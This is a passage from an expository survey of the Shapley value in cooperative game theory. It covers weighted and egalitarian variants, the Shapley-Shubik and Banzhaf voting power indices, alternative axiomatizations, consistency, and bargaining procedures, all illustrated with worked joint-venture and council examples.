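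The additivity axiom looks most natural in accounting. If three departments share a building, their bills should not depend on whether an accountant records its costs as one item or as separate items for construction and heating. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could be reinterpreted, and joint cost allocation has been a standard application since. The objection to additivity still has force for negotiations, although H. Peyton Young later derived the same value without that axiom.

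### Players who differ in size or effort

Symmetry requires that two players receive the same value if they add the same worth to every coalition containing neither of them. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, begin with a project that earns 1 if two players cooperate and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value gives each player 1/2. But one player may have to put in much more effort or may represent a much larger constituency, and the worths do not reflect either difference.

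Shapley had already proposed a remedy in his 1953 doctoral thesis. In a weighted Shapley value, each player has a positive weight, and the members of a coalition split its dividend in proportion to their weights. If firm 1 in the joint venture has weight 2 and the other firms have weight 1, firm 1 gets 4/3 from the first pair's dividend, 2/3 from the second pair's and 1/2 from the dividend of all three. The resulting payoffs are (5/2, 11/12, 7/12), compared with (11/6, 4/3, 5/6) for equal weights.

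A larger weight can also reduce a player's payoff when some dividends are negative. If player 2 in the glove game has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, player 2 still gets 1/6, while player 3, the other right-glove owner, rises from 1/6 to 1/4. With weight 3, player 2 falls to 3/20. This happens because, in Kalai and Samet's description, the order of arrival is filled from the back by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining players with probability proportional to weight, so heavy players tend to arrive late. Arriving late helps a player whose consent everyone needs, but a right-glove owner who arrives last adds nothing because the other two players already have a pair.

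Kalai and Samet characterized this family by keeping efficiency, additivity and the null player property and replacing symmetry with two conditions. The first is that no player gets a negative payoff in a game where adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. The second concerns partners, a group whose members contribute nothing to any coalition of outsiders unless the whole group is present. If the partners divide their joint payoff again in a game where all of them are needed, each should receive the same amount as before. The rules that satisfy these five axioms are the weighted Shapley values, including versions that give some players zero weight when they share with others.

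The axioms do not determine the weights. Kalai and Samet mention bargaining ability, patience and past experience as possible sources, and they examine constituency size in detail. Suppose that player 1 represents three people and player 2 represents one, and that the two players earn 1 by cooperating. If all four people have to agree, the ordinary Shapley value gives each person 1/4, so player 1's group gets 3/4. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same split. But if any one of the three can act for player 1's group, the group gets only 1/4, because its members are substitutes for one another, and the person player 2 represents gets 3/4. A group's size can therefore raise or lower its share, depending on whether all its members must agree or any one of them can act for it.

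This example also suggests the best defence of symmetry. If effort matters, one can subtract its cost from the worths, and if constituents matter, one can treat them as the players. Symmetry then rules out paying players differently for reasons that the game leaves out. This defence requires a sufficiently complete description of the situation, which is often unrealistic in negotiations.

*Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values* proposes conditions that are weaker forms of symmetry, and points out that Kalai and Samet's two conditions are not. One of the proposed conditions requires only that players who depend on each other have payoffs of the same sign. Kalai and Samet also found that symmetry can follow from conditions that do not assume it. They defined a second family of rules for groups in which any one representative is as good as all of them. With three or more players,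 the ordinary Shapley value is the only rule with strictly positive weights that belongs to both families.

### Paying players who add nothing

Under the null player property, a partner who contributes nothing to the firm during a year of illness receives nothing, though many people would still think it fair to pay them.

Changing only the null player axiom can turn the Shapley value into equal division. In *Null or Nullifying Players*, van den Brink (2007) replaced it with the requirement that nullifying players get 0. A player is nullifying if every coalition containing that player is worth 0. With this change, the four axioms give every player v(N)/n, however little some of them contribute.

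The proof has the same form as Shapley's but uses different component games. Take a game in which a single coalition T has worth c and all others have worth 0. If T is not the grand coalition, everyone outside T is a nullifying player and gets 0. The members of T share v(N) = 0, so by symmetry each of them also gets 0. If T is the grand coalition, each player gets c/n by symmetry. Any game is a sum of such games, one for each coalition, so by additivity each player gets v(N)/n.

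Equal division would give each glove owner 1/3 and each firm in the joint venture 4/3. *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (van den Brink, Funaki and Ju, 2013) studies egalitarian Shapley values, which are weighted averages of the Shapley value and equal division. Equal weights give the three firms 19/12, 4/3 and 13/12. *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution* (van den Brink and Funaki, 2025) reviews the axioms for rules of this kind and bargaining procedures that lead to them.

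Whether to accept the axiom depends on what the value is used for. A firm that wants to support members who cannot contribute has good reason to reject it, but should probably limit who counts as a member, because otherwise anyone could reduce the others' shares by joining. The axiom is much harder to reject when the value measures influence. Equal division would give Luxembourg a sixth of the power in the original EEC Council, where it was a null player.

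### Does the whole group form?

Narahari notes that the Shapley value implicitly assumes that the grand coalition forms, because the payoffs always add up to v(N). That can be a bad assumption. Suppose two firms can earn 6 together, but all three firms would earn only 4 because the third causes conflict, and no other coalition earns anything. The Shapley value is (7/3, 7/3, −2/3), so the third firm would have to pay 2/3 to take part in a venture that the other two would be better off running without it.

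One answer is to redefine the worth of a coalition as the most its members could earn by splitting up in the best way. Here the three firms together would be worth 6, since the third could stay idle, and the value would be (3, 3, 0). Efficiency then requires only that the players waste nothing, but groups that bargain sometimes waste a great deal.

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber distinguish between using a value to divide a fixed amount fairly and using it to describe a player's prospects in a given role. Efficiency is a natural requirement for the first use, but it is less obvious why the players' numbers should add up to a particular total in the second. Dropping the efficiency axiom allows other averages of marginal contributions, including the Banzhaf index.

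### Power in committees

Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied the value to simple games in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They wanted to help people who design legislatures, because a voting system can contain a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. Their measure is now called the Shapley-Shubik index.

When voters join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them, the pivot, turns it from losing to winning. A voter's index is the share of all n! orders in which that voter is the pivot. One can think of an order as ranking voters from strongest to weakest support for a bill. The pivot is then the last voter whose support is needed to pass the bill.

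*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes the index as a voter's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition. This is right when everyone has one vote, but not in general. In the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], let A, B and C be the members with 35, 20 and 15 votes. If they arrive in the order C, B, A, then A is the pivot, but the coalition ABC is not minimal because it would still win without C.

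For five voters, the second formula gives each swing a weight of 1/20 if the losing coalition has one or three members and 1/30 if it has two. No swing in the council involves a losing coalition of any other size.

| Voter | Swings with 1 other | Swings with 2 others | Swings with 3 others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9/20 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/5 |
| C, D or E | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7/60 |

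A is the pivot in 54 of the 120 orders, B in 24, and C, D and E in 14 each. A is the pivot whenever it arrives third or fourth, and when B arrives first and A second. By this measure, A has 35% of the votes and 45% of the power, B has 20% of both, and C, D and E each have 15% of the votes and less than 12% of the power.

In the UN Security Council, again ignoring abstentions, an elected member is the pivot only when it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. This happens in about 0.19% of orders, so its index is about 0.19%. Each permanent member's index is about 19.6%, roughly 105 times as large. The core gives elected members nothing, so the Shapley value and the core are closer here than in the glove game.

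Shapley and Shubik also found, less predictably, that a council's share of power increases when more of its members must agree to pass a bill. Suppose a bill needs the mayor's consent and the votes of M out of N councillors. The ratio of the mayor's power to the whole council's is N − M + 1 to M. With nine councillors, the mayor has half of the power if five councillors must agree, but only 30% if seven must. The mayor's share falls because the mayor's consent is less often the last thing needed to pass the bill.

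In Shapley and Shubik's results on shareholders, power depends heavily on the number of large owners. If one person owns 40% of a company and thousands of small investors own the rest, the large owner has about two-thirds of the power under majority rule. If two people own 40% each, the small investors hold only 20% of the shares but have about half of the power. A small investor is the pivot whenever exactly one large owner arrives before half of the small investors have arrived. Shapley and Shubik noted that small holders then have more power per share than the large ones, and thought this made the arrangement highly unstable. The two large owners could take complete control by merging.

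### Replacing additivity for votes

The uniqueness proof does not carry over directly to voting. In the sum of two simple games, the grand coalition is worth 2, so the sum is not a simple game. Shapley and Shubik justified their index partly by additivity, which they applied to a committee system with two strictly independent parts. But among simple games alone, additivity never applies, and many rules satisfy the remaining axioms. The normalised Banzhaf index, for instance, also satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player property. It divides each council member's swings by the total, which gives (11/25, 1/5, 3/25, 3/25, 3/25).

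Dubey showed that the axioms do not determine a unique index for simple games, and repaired the theorem by replacing additivity with what is now called the transfer axiom. From two voting rules v and w, one can make a rule v ∨ w under which a coalition wins if it wins under at least one of them, and a rule v ∧ w under which it must win under both. The axiom is

φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

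If a coalition wins in both v and w, it also wins in both v ∨ w and v ∧ w, and if it wins in only one of v and w, it wins only in v ∨ w. So the coalition's worths in v and w always have the same sum as its worths in v ∨ w and v ∧ w. The transfer axiom is the part of additivity that can be stated using only simple games.

The transfer axiom is enough to restore the proof. Any simple game is the ∨ of the unanimity games of its minimal winning coalitions. The glove game is simple and equals u_12 ∨ u_13, while u_12 ∧ u_13 is u_123. The other axioms fix the index for these three unanimity games, and the transfer axiom then gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the glove game. Games with more minimal winning coalitions can be handled by adding the coalitions one at a time.

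Malawski objects that the axiom is mathematically convenient but "has no natural interpretation". It does look like a property chosen to make a proof work. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* offers a clearer restatement and a weaker substitute. One equivalent version is fairly easy to understand. If a coalition is minimal winning under two different rules, and a reform makes that coalition lose while changing nothing else, the reform must change each voter's index by the same amount under both rules. This is a real restriction, because one could think that losing one way to win matters more to a voter who has few others.

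A condition of this type is also sufficient outside voting. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* (1995) shows that weakening additivity for all games with transferable utility still gives the same values.

Researchers have since looked for better axioms to combine with the transfer axiom. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, combines it with the dummy axiom and a condition on removing voters. For each set of voters, there must be at least one game without veto players in which each voter's power equals the average of that voter's power in the games with one player missing. The council is such a game. If the quota stays the same, A's index is 1/2 without B, 7/12 without any one of C, D or E, and 0 when A is missing. The average over these five cases is 9/20, which is A's index in the full council. The transfer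 and dummy axioms then extend the result to all other games.

A voting rule may not be a game in the required sense. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, describe the step from values to voting as a sleight of hand that produced a game without players. A voting rule specifies which coalitions can pass a bill, but not the voters' preferences or what they are bargaining over. If the winners have a fixed budget to divide, a worth of 1 has a clear meaning and the shares should add up to it. Efficiency is much harder to justify when the winners only pass a bill that affects everyone, because there is nothing to divide.

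## Other routes to the Shapley value

Luce and Raiffa's objection to additivity matters less because the Shapley value can be derived without that axiom. Several theorems instead use conditions on how payoffs respond when a game changes or a player leaves. Other results derive the value from rules for bargaining.

### Payoffs that depend only on a player's own contributions

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if each of player i's marginal contributions is at least as large in game v as in game w, then i's payoff is at least as large in v as in w. The Shapley value meets this condition because it averages those contributions with fixed positive weights. Young proved that no other efficient and symmetric rule does, and published the theorem in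 1985.

His proof uses only a weaker consequence, now called marginality: a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same payoff in both. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this implies the null player property. Symmetry and efficiency give every player 0 in the game where every coalition is worth 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, all zero, and so also gets 0.

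The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of coalitions with a non-zero dividend. In a version that covers all games, it runs as follows:

1. If no coalition has a non-zero dividend, everyone gets 0.
2. Suppose the axioms fix all payoffs in games with at most k non-zero dividends, and take a game with k + 1 of them. Let R be the set of players who belong to all k + 1 coalitions.
3. If player i is outside R, at least one of these coalitions excludes i. Delete the dividends of all the coalitions that exclude i. This leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, and the smaller game has at most k non-zero dividends, so the axioms already fix i's payoff.
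4. The members of R are interchangeable, because every coalition with a dividend contains all of them. By symmetry they get equal payoffs, and by efficiency they share whatever the others have left.

The axioms therefore allow at most one rule, and the Shapley value satisfies them. Young worked with superadditive games, so he wrote each game as a symmetric game minus positive multiples of unanimity games. Deleting a subtracted term then always leaves a superadditive game.

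The joint venture has dividends of 2 for firms 1 and 2, 1 for firms 1 and 3, and 1 for all three. We can find firm 2's payoff by deleting the dividend for firms 1 and 3. Firm 3 then contributes only to the three-firm dividend, so it gets 1/3. Firms 1 and 2 are interchangeable and share the other 8/3 equally, so firm 2 gets 4/3. We can find firm 3's payoff by deleting the dividend for firms 1 and 2 instead. Firm 2 then gets 1/3, and firms 1 and 3 share the other 5/3 equally, so firm 3 gets 5/6. In the original game, firm 1 gets the remaining 11/6 of the total of 4.

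Marginality follows from the axioms it replaces, additivity and the null player axiom. If i has the same marginal contributions in v and w, then i is a null player in v − w and gets 0 there, so by additivity i gets the same in v as in w. Young remarked that his condition "seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself", and that the rest of the characterization comes from efficiency and symmetry.

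The condition is still restrictive, and the nucleolus violates it. Firm 2's marginal contributions are the same whether or not firms 1 and 3 have joint business of their own. Yet adding that business changes the nucleolus from (5/4, 5/4, 1/2) to (3/2, 3/2, 1), so firm 2 gains 1/4 from business it has no part in.

That seems to favour marginality if the aim is to pay firms for what they contribute. The case is less clear in a negotiation, where firm 1's business with firm 3 might well lead it to bargain harder or less hard with firm 2. Marginality excludes both effects. Someone who agrees with Luce and Raiffa that contracts interact should probably reject marginality as well as additivity.

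### What each player loses when another leaves

Roger Myerson's condition of balanced contributions (1980) compares players in pairs. Player i must lose as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves:

φ_i(N) − φ_i(N without j) = φ_j(N) − φ_j(N without i).

In the joint venture, firm 1 gets 11/6. If firm 3 leaves, firms 1 and 2 share 2 equally, so firm 1 gets 1 and loses 5/6. If firm 1 leaves, firm 3 earns nothing, so it also loses 5/6, its whole payoff.

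The losses match because firms 1 and 3 share equally in the dividend of every coalition that contains both. When firm 3 leaves, the dividends of all coalitions containing it disappear, and firm 1 loses its shares of those that also contain firm 1, which are 1/2 from the pair and 1/3 from the three-firm coalition. When firm 1 leaves, firm 3 loses the same shares.

Efficiency and balanced contributions together determine the Shapley value, without symmetry, additivity or the null player property. Efficiency fixes the payoff in one-player games. Once the payoffs are fixed in all smaller games, balanced contributions fix the difference between any two players' payoffs, and efficiency fixes the total. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014) generalize this theorem in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*.

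In the joint venture, firm 1 would get 1/2 without firm 2, and firm 2 would get 0 without firm 1, so firm 1 must get 1/2 more than firm 2. The same comparison shows that firm 1 must get 1 more than firm 3. Since the payoffs must add up to 4, firm 1 gets 11/6.

The Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to all of a player's marginal contributions, passes the same test. It gives the three firms 7/4, 5/4 and 3/4. Firm 1 would get 1 without firm 3, a loss of 3/4, and firm 3 would also lose 3/4 without firm 1. Efficiency distinguishes the two values here, because the Banzhaf payoffs add up to 15/4 and the firms have 4 to divide.

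Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, describe balanced contributions as a statement about fairness, unlike additivity. It is intuitively appealing because neither of two players can threaten the other with a larger loss than the other can threaten in return. But the balance holds only between individuals. If firms 2 and 3 left together, firm 1 would lose 11/6, whereas if firm 1 left, firms 2 and 3 would lose 13/6 between them. Firms 2 and 3 could reasonably ask why the rule applies only to single departures.

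Casajus (2021), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Shapley value*, combined this idea with Young's. A second-order marginal contribution is the change that one player makes to another's marginal contribution. Firm 3 adds 0 on its own and 1 when it joins firm 1, so firm 1 raises firm 3's contribution by 1. Firm 3 adds 0 when it joins firm 2 and 2 when it joins firms 1 and 2, so firm 1 raises firm 3's contribution by 2 when firm 2 is already present.

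The matching second-order payoff is what firm 3 would lose if firm 1 left. The theorem says that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that meets two conditions:

- If two players have the same effects on a third player's marginal contributions, they have the same effect on that player's payoff.
- A player's effect on another's payoff depends only on the player's effects on the other's marginal contributions.

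Casajus and Takeng give a formula for the weights. With three players, an effect has weight 1/6 when nobody else is present and 1/3 when the remaining player is present. Firm 1's effect on firm 3's payoff is therefore 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, as before. The theorem is useful when a player matters mainly by making others productive, as the patent holder does.

### A single number for each game

Players' marginal contributions to the grand coalition can add up to more than v(N), as they do in the joint venture. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1989) still paid players their marginal contributions, but measured them with another function P, the potential, instead of the worth function. Each player i receives P(N) − P(N without i), and these payments add up to exactly v(N).

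The only requirements are that P is 0 when there are no players and that these payments add up to v(N) in every game. As Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, shows, rearranging the second requirement gives

P(N) = (1/n) × [v(N) + the sum over all i of P(N without i)].

The potential of a game thus follows from the potentials of its smaller games, so there is exactly one such function. Starting from single firms, which have potential 0, the joint venture gives P(12) = 1, P(13) = 1/2 and P(23) = 0. For all three firms,

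P(123) = (4 + 1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 11/6.

Firm 1 gets 11/6 − 0 = 11/6, firm 2 gets 11/6 − 1/2 = 4/3, and firm 3 gets 11/6 − 1 = 5/6. These payoffs are the Shapley value. Firm 1's payoff equals the whole potential only because the game with just the other two firms has zero potential.

Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities*, interpret the potential more concretely, building on a formula that Casajus found in 2014. Players enter a restaurant one at a time, and each newcomer is equally likely to sit at an empty table or next to any one of the players already there. The players at each table form a coalition, and the potential is the expected total worth of these coalitions.

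With three firms, all three sit at one table with probability 1/3, and each of the three ways to seat two together and one apart has probability 1/6. The expected total is 4/3 + (2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 11/6. A player's Shapley value is the expected amount the player adds to a table when arriving last.

A potential automatically produces balanced contributions. If j leaves, player i loses

P(N) − P(N without i) − P(N without j) + P(N without i and j),

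and exchanging i and j leaves this expression unchanged.

### Settling with one player and carrying on

Suppose the firms agree on the Shapley value, and firm 3 leaves with its 5/6. The other two then apply the same rule to the game that remains. A rule is consistent if the remaining players always get the same payoffs as before. Whether a rule is consistent depends on how the remaining game is defined.

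Hart and Mas-Colell defined a reduced game for the players in T who stay. A group S of these players may work with everyone who is leaving, but must pay them what the rule would give them in the game containing only S and the leavers:

v'(S) = v(S ∪ leavers) − the leavers' payoffs in that smaller game.

After firm 3 leaves the joint venture with its 5/6, firms 1 and 2 together have 4 − 5/6 = 19/6. Firm 1 could earn 1 with firm 3 but would owe firm 3 half of that, so firm 1's own worth is 1/2. Firm 2's own worth is 0. If each gets its own worth and half of the remaining 8/3, firm 1 gets 11/6 and firm 2 gets 4/3, as before.

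This way of splitting two-player games is called "standard", and the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus all use it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only consistent rule that is standard for two players.

The proof can go through Myerson's condition. Reduce any game to players i and j. The worth of i alone in the reduced game is then exactly what i would get in the original game without j. Under the standard split, the difference between the two payoffs equals the difference between the two stand-alone worths, so

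φ_i(N) − φ_j(N) = φ_i(N without j) − φ_j(N without i),

which is balanced contributions with the terms rearranged. The standard split also makes the rule efficient in larger games, because the last two players share everything that the others have not received. For this reason, the results on balanced contributions, the potential and consistency are closer to one theorem in three forms than to three separate arguments for the same value.

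Consistency alone does not favour the Shapley value over other values. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, compares several reduced games, including one that Sobolev used in 1975 to characterize the Shapley value. When one player leaves and m players stay, Sobolev's reduced game assigns each group of s stayers a weighted average of two amounts. The first, with weight s/m, is what the group earns with the leaver minus the leaver's agreed payoff. The second, with weight 1 − s/m, is what the group earns without the leaver.

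After firm 3 leaves with 5/6, this gives firm 1 alone 1/12 and firm 2 alone −5/12. These values differ from the 1/2 and 0 above, but firm 1's is still 1/2 higher than firm 2's, so the payoffs are the same.

In a third reduced game, from Morton Davis and Michael Maschler, each group chooses which of the players who left to keep working with at the agreed payments. Consistency under this definition leads to the prenucleolus, a variant of the nucleolus that drops the requirement that nobody gets less than their stand-alone worth.

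Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, make the dependence on definitions especially clear. They studied groups whose membership cannot change, such as the departments of a firm. A player with a settled payment stays in the game but no longer affects what the others have to divide. They wrote down three versions of this condition and applied each to all efficient, linear and symmetric rules. Each version selected a different rule:

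| Rule | How it works | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Average marginal contribution over all orders | (11/6, 4/3, 5/6) |
| CIS value | Stand-alone worth, plus an equal share of what is left | (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) |
| ENSC value | Contribution to the grand coalition, less an equal share of the excess | (7/3, 4/3, 1/3) |

With three players, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the CIS value and the ENSC value. Under the CIS value, the differences between players' payoffs depend only on what each player can earn alone. Under the ENSC value, they depend only on what the others can earn without that player. Anyone who defends the Shapley value by its consistency therefore has to defend a particular account of what the remaining players can earn.

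### A bargaining procedure with a risk of exclusion

None of these theorems says how players would come to agree on the value. John Nash had proposed in the 1950s that cooperative solutions should also have a foundation in explicit bargaining, and Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, gave one for the Shapley value. Their procedure applies to games in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, and it has these rules:

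1. One of the active players becomes the proposer, each with the same probability. At the start, everyone is active.
2. The proposer offers a division of what the active players can earn together.
3. The others accept or reject in turn. If all accept, the procedure ends with those payments.
4. If anyone rejects, then with probability ρ the same players begin another round. With probability 1 − ρ the proposer drops out with a payoff of 0, and the rest continue without the proposer.

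The result concerns stationary subgame perfect equilibria. In these equilibria, each player's strategy must be the best available at every point in the procedure, and it may depend only on who is still active and what is on offer, not on earlier rounds.

A responder will accept an offer that is at least as good as their expected payoff from rejecting it. After a rejection, bargaining continues with everybody with probability ρ and without the proposer with probability 1 − ρ. The proposer offers each responder exactly this expected payoff and keeps the rest.

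Suppose ρ = 0, so a rejected proposer always leaves. If firm 2 proposes, firms 1 and 3 know that they could divide 1 equally without it. Firm 2 therefore offers them 1/2 each and keeps 3. The complete list of equilibrium offers is as follows:

| Proposer | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Firm 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 11/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

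Proposer i keeps v(N) − v(N without i), the proposer's full marginal contribution to the grand coalition. Everyone else gets their expected payoff in the game without i. The proposer is thus like the last player to arrive in a random order, and the average payoff over proposers is the Shapley value.

Before anyone knows who will propose, expected payoffs equal the Shapley value for every ρ below 1. A higher ρ only brings the individual offers closer to that value. At ρ = 0, firm 1 may end up with anything from 1/2 to 4, but at ρ = 0.9 it gets between 1.70 and 2.05.

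### The assumptions behind the bargaining result

Perhaps the most important detail is who leaves after a rejection. Hart and Mas-Colell found that if a randomly chosen responder drops out and the proposer stays, the average payoffs are an equal division of v(N). If sometimes the proposer drops out and sometimes a responder does, the result is a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value. A proposer who risks exclusion can present the others with an ultimatum, because they would lose the proposer's contribution if the proposer left. Without that risk, contributions have no effect on the average payoffs.

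The expected payoffs also depend on the players having equal chances of proposing. If firm 1 is twice as likely to propose as either of the other firms, its expected payoff rises from 11/6 to 5/2, which is its weighted Shapley value when it has weight 2 and the others have weight 1. Nothing in the procedure justifies giving players who differ in patience or status the same chance to make an offer, so symmetry is an assumption here, as it is in the axioms.

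Delay can also change the outcome. In the 1996 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell wrote that time discounting "would not add anything essential to the analysis". Calvo and Gutiérrez-López showed that this needs a good deal of caution. Suppose that a payment one round later is worth only δ times as much. Average payoffs are then a discounted Shapley value, which is the Shapley value of a game in which the worth of each coalition with s members is first multiplied by α^(n−s), where

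α = δ(1 − ρ)/(1 − δρ).

When α is 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value, and when α is 0, it is equal division. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by 1% and a rejected proposer drops out 1% of the time, α is about 0.50, and the joint venture's payoffs are about (1.58, 1.33, 1.08). If the dropout risk shrinks further while the loss from delay stays fixed, the payoffs approach 4/3 each.

This is because every rejection now leaves the proposer worse off, which gives the responders bargaining power unrelated to their contributions. When rounds are very short, the outcome depends on how the risk of exclusion per unit of time compares with the players' impatience. The Shapley value is a reasonable prediction when players mainly fear being shut out, but equal division is the better guess when everyone is certain to stay in the negotiation and mainly wants to finish.

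The procedure also fails to give the Shapley value when a player's presence does harm. For the two firms that could earn 6 together but only 4 with a third firm, the third firm's Shapley value is −2/3. No firm has to accept a negative payoff in this procedure, because it can refuse every such offer and leave with 0.

### Demands, bids and buyouts

In Eyal Winter's procedure (1994), players make demands instead of offers. A randomly chosen player announces how much he or she wants for joining any coalition, then names the next player to speak. Once a coalition can meet all its members' demands, it can form, and its members receive what they asked for.

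In *An experiment on the Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) test Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure and Winter's procedure in the laboratory and compare them on a three-player game. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 20, 20 and 30. Players 1 and 2 together earn 45, players 1 and 3 earn 55, players 2 and 3 earn 60, and all three earn 100. If player 1 moves first, player 1 gets 40 under either procedure, because the other two could earn 60 without player 1. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, players 2 and 3 then get the Shapley value of their own two-player game, which is 25 for player 2 and 35 for player 3. Under Winter's rules, if player 2 speaks next, player 2 demands 30, the amount he or she adds to what player 3 can earn alone, and player 3 gets the remaining 30.

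In each of Winter's equilibrium outcomes, players thus receive their marginal contributions for one order of arrival, read backwards, and the average is again the Shapley value. The result holds for strictly convex games, a much smaller class than Hart and Mas-Colell's. An advantage of Winter's procedure is that nobody has to propose a complete division, a requirement that may be unrealistic when players know little about each other.

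David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein (2001) replaced the random choice of proposer with bidding. Each player offers a payment to every other player for the right to propose, and the player with the highest net bid wins and pays the promised amounts. The winner then makes an offer. If anyone rejects it, the winner leaves with his or her stand-alone worth and the others start again.

Firm 1 would bid 4/3 to firm 2 and 5/6 to firm 3, the amounts they would lose if it left. After winning, it would offer them nothing more and keep 4 − 13/6 = 11/6. Because contributions are balanced, firms 2 and 3 bid the same amounts to firm 1, so every net bid is zero and no firm gains by winning. If each player adds at least his or her own worth to any coalition, the players get exactly the Shapley value in every equilibrium, whoever proposes.

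Faruk Gul published the earliest of these models in 1989. In it, players meet in random pairs, and one can buy the other's resources and rights and continue bargaining with both sets. Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, kept the buyouts but let players choose whom to approach. With that change, if some smaller coalition can earn something and some player adds something to the grand coalition, then for a range of discount factors no stationary equilibrium is efficient. The joint venture meets both conditions. The random meetings therefore matter to Gul's model, but people in real negotiations usually choose their partners.

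### Where the routes separate

Having many characterizations of the Shapley value is most useful for answering objections to a single axiom. Someone who finds additivity arbitrary can accept the value because of balanced contributions, and someone who distrusts comparisons with smaller games can use Young's theorem. The number of characterizations is weaker evidence that the value is right, because they have so much in common, above all efficiency, the requirement to divide exactly v(N). The Banzhaf value also satisfies symmetry, marginality and balanced contributions, so a critic who rejects efficiency cannot use these conditions to choose between the two values.

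The approaches also give different results when players cannot transfer payoffs one for one. Suppose two players get 0 if they disagree, and player 1 must give up 2 units for every unit that reaches player 2, so the possible agreements satisfy x1 + 2 × x2 = 2. The potential approach with equal weights gives each player 2/3. In Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure, the expected payoffs are 1 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

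Hart notes that using a single potential for everyone involves comparing the players' utilities. He describes a repair that adjusts the weights until they match the rate at which players can exchange payoffs, which leads to a value that John Harsanyi proposed in 1963. Harsanyi's value agrees with the bargaining procedure when there are two players. With more players, the procedure leads to the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen, which generally differs from Harsanyi's. Shapley's 1969 extension is a third value. When payoffs are transferable, all three values are the same.

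In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2010) linked the Shapley value to a procedure based on committed threats. But they found that without transferable payoffs, the usual list of what each coalition can achieve may be inadequate, even in standard exchange economies.

Externalities cause a different problem. In a market with four identical firms, a cartel's profit depends on how the other firms group themselves. In suitable units it is 144/(m + 1)², where m is the number of cartels, counting a firm on its own as a cartel. Firm 1 earns 9 if it faces firms 2 and 3 together and firm 4 alone, but 16 if the other three act as one. Balanced contributions and consistency both require firm 1's profit against firms 2 and 3 together in the game without firm 4, which the original game does not determine.

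Casajus and colleagues let firm 4 stay alone or link up with any outsider, with equal probability. Firm 1 is then worth 9/3 + 2 × 16/3, or about 13.7, compared with 16 in a market that had only three firms to begin with. With this way of removing players, balanced contributions and both Sobolev's and Hart and Mas-Colell's forms of consistency select the same extension of the Shapley value. This extension averages each coalition's worth over the possible groupings of outsiders, using the probabilities from the restaurant, and then applies the ordinary Shapley value.

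This is a useful result in a field with many competing extensions, most based on additivity. But the agreement is partly by design, because the 2024 paper used this way of removing players so that the game would have a potential with the restaurant formula. Other ways of removing players also produce a potential, each with its own value.

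## The Banzhaf index and what it measures

The Banzhaf index drops the requirement that the players' numbers add up to a fixed total. In a simple game with n voters, the absolute Banzhaf index of voter i is

β_i = (number of swings for i) / 2^(n−1).

The other voters can form 2^(n−1) coalitions, and the index β_i is the share of them that voter i turns from losing to winning by joining. If each of the other voters decides by an independent fair coin toss, all these coalitions are equally likely, so β_i is the probability that i's vote decides the result.

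In the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the swings are 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 out of a possible 16, so the index is (11/16, 5/16, 3/16, 3/16, 3/16). Its values sum to 25/16, the average number of decisive voters per vote. Two voters are decisive if only A and B vote yes, since either could defeat the bill by switching, and none are if all five vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index always sums to 1 because each order of arrival has exactly one pivot.

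### Winning and being decisive

A voter's chance of ending up on the winning side is closely related to the index. Suppose that voter i also tosses a coin, and consider the votes of everyone else:

1. With probability β_i, the others' votes leave the decision to i, who then wins for certain.
2. With probability 1 − β_i, the result is already settled, and i's coin agrees with it half the time.

The chance of being on the winning side is therefore

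β_i + (1 − β_i)/2 = 1/2 + β_i/2.

In the council, A wins 27/32 of the time, B 21/32, and C, D and E 19/32 each. A null player wins half the time, by luck. The identity depends on the coin tosses, because a null player who instead usually agrees with the majority will usually win while still having no influence.

### One idea, several inventors

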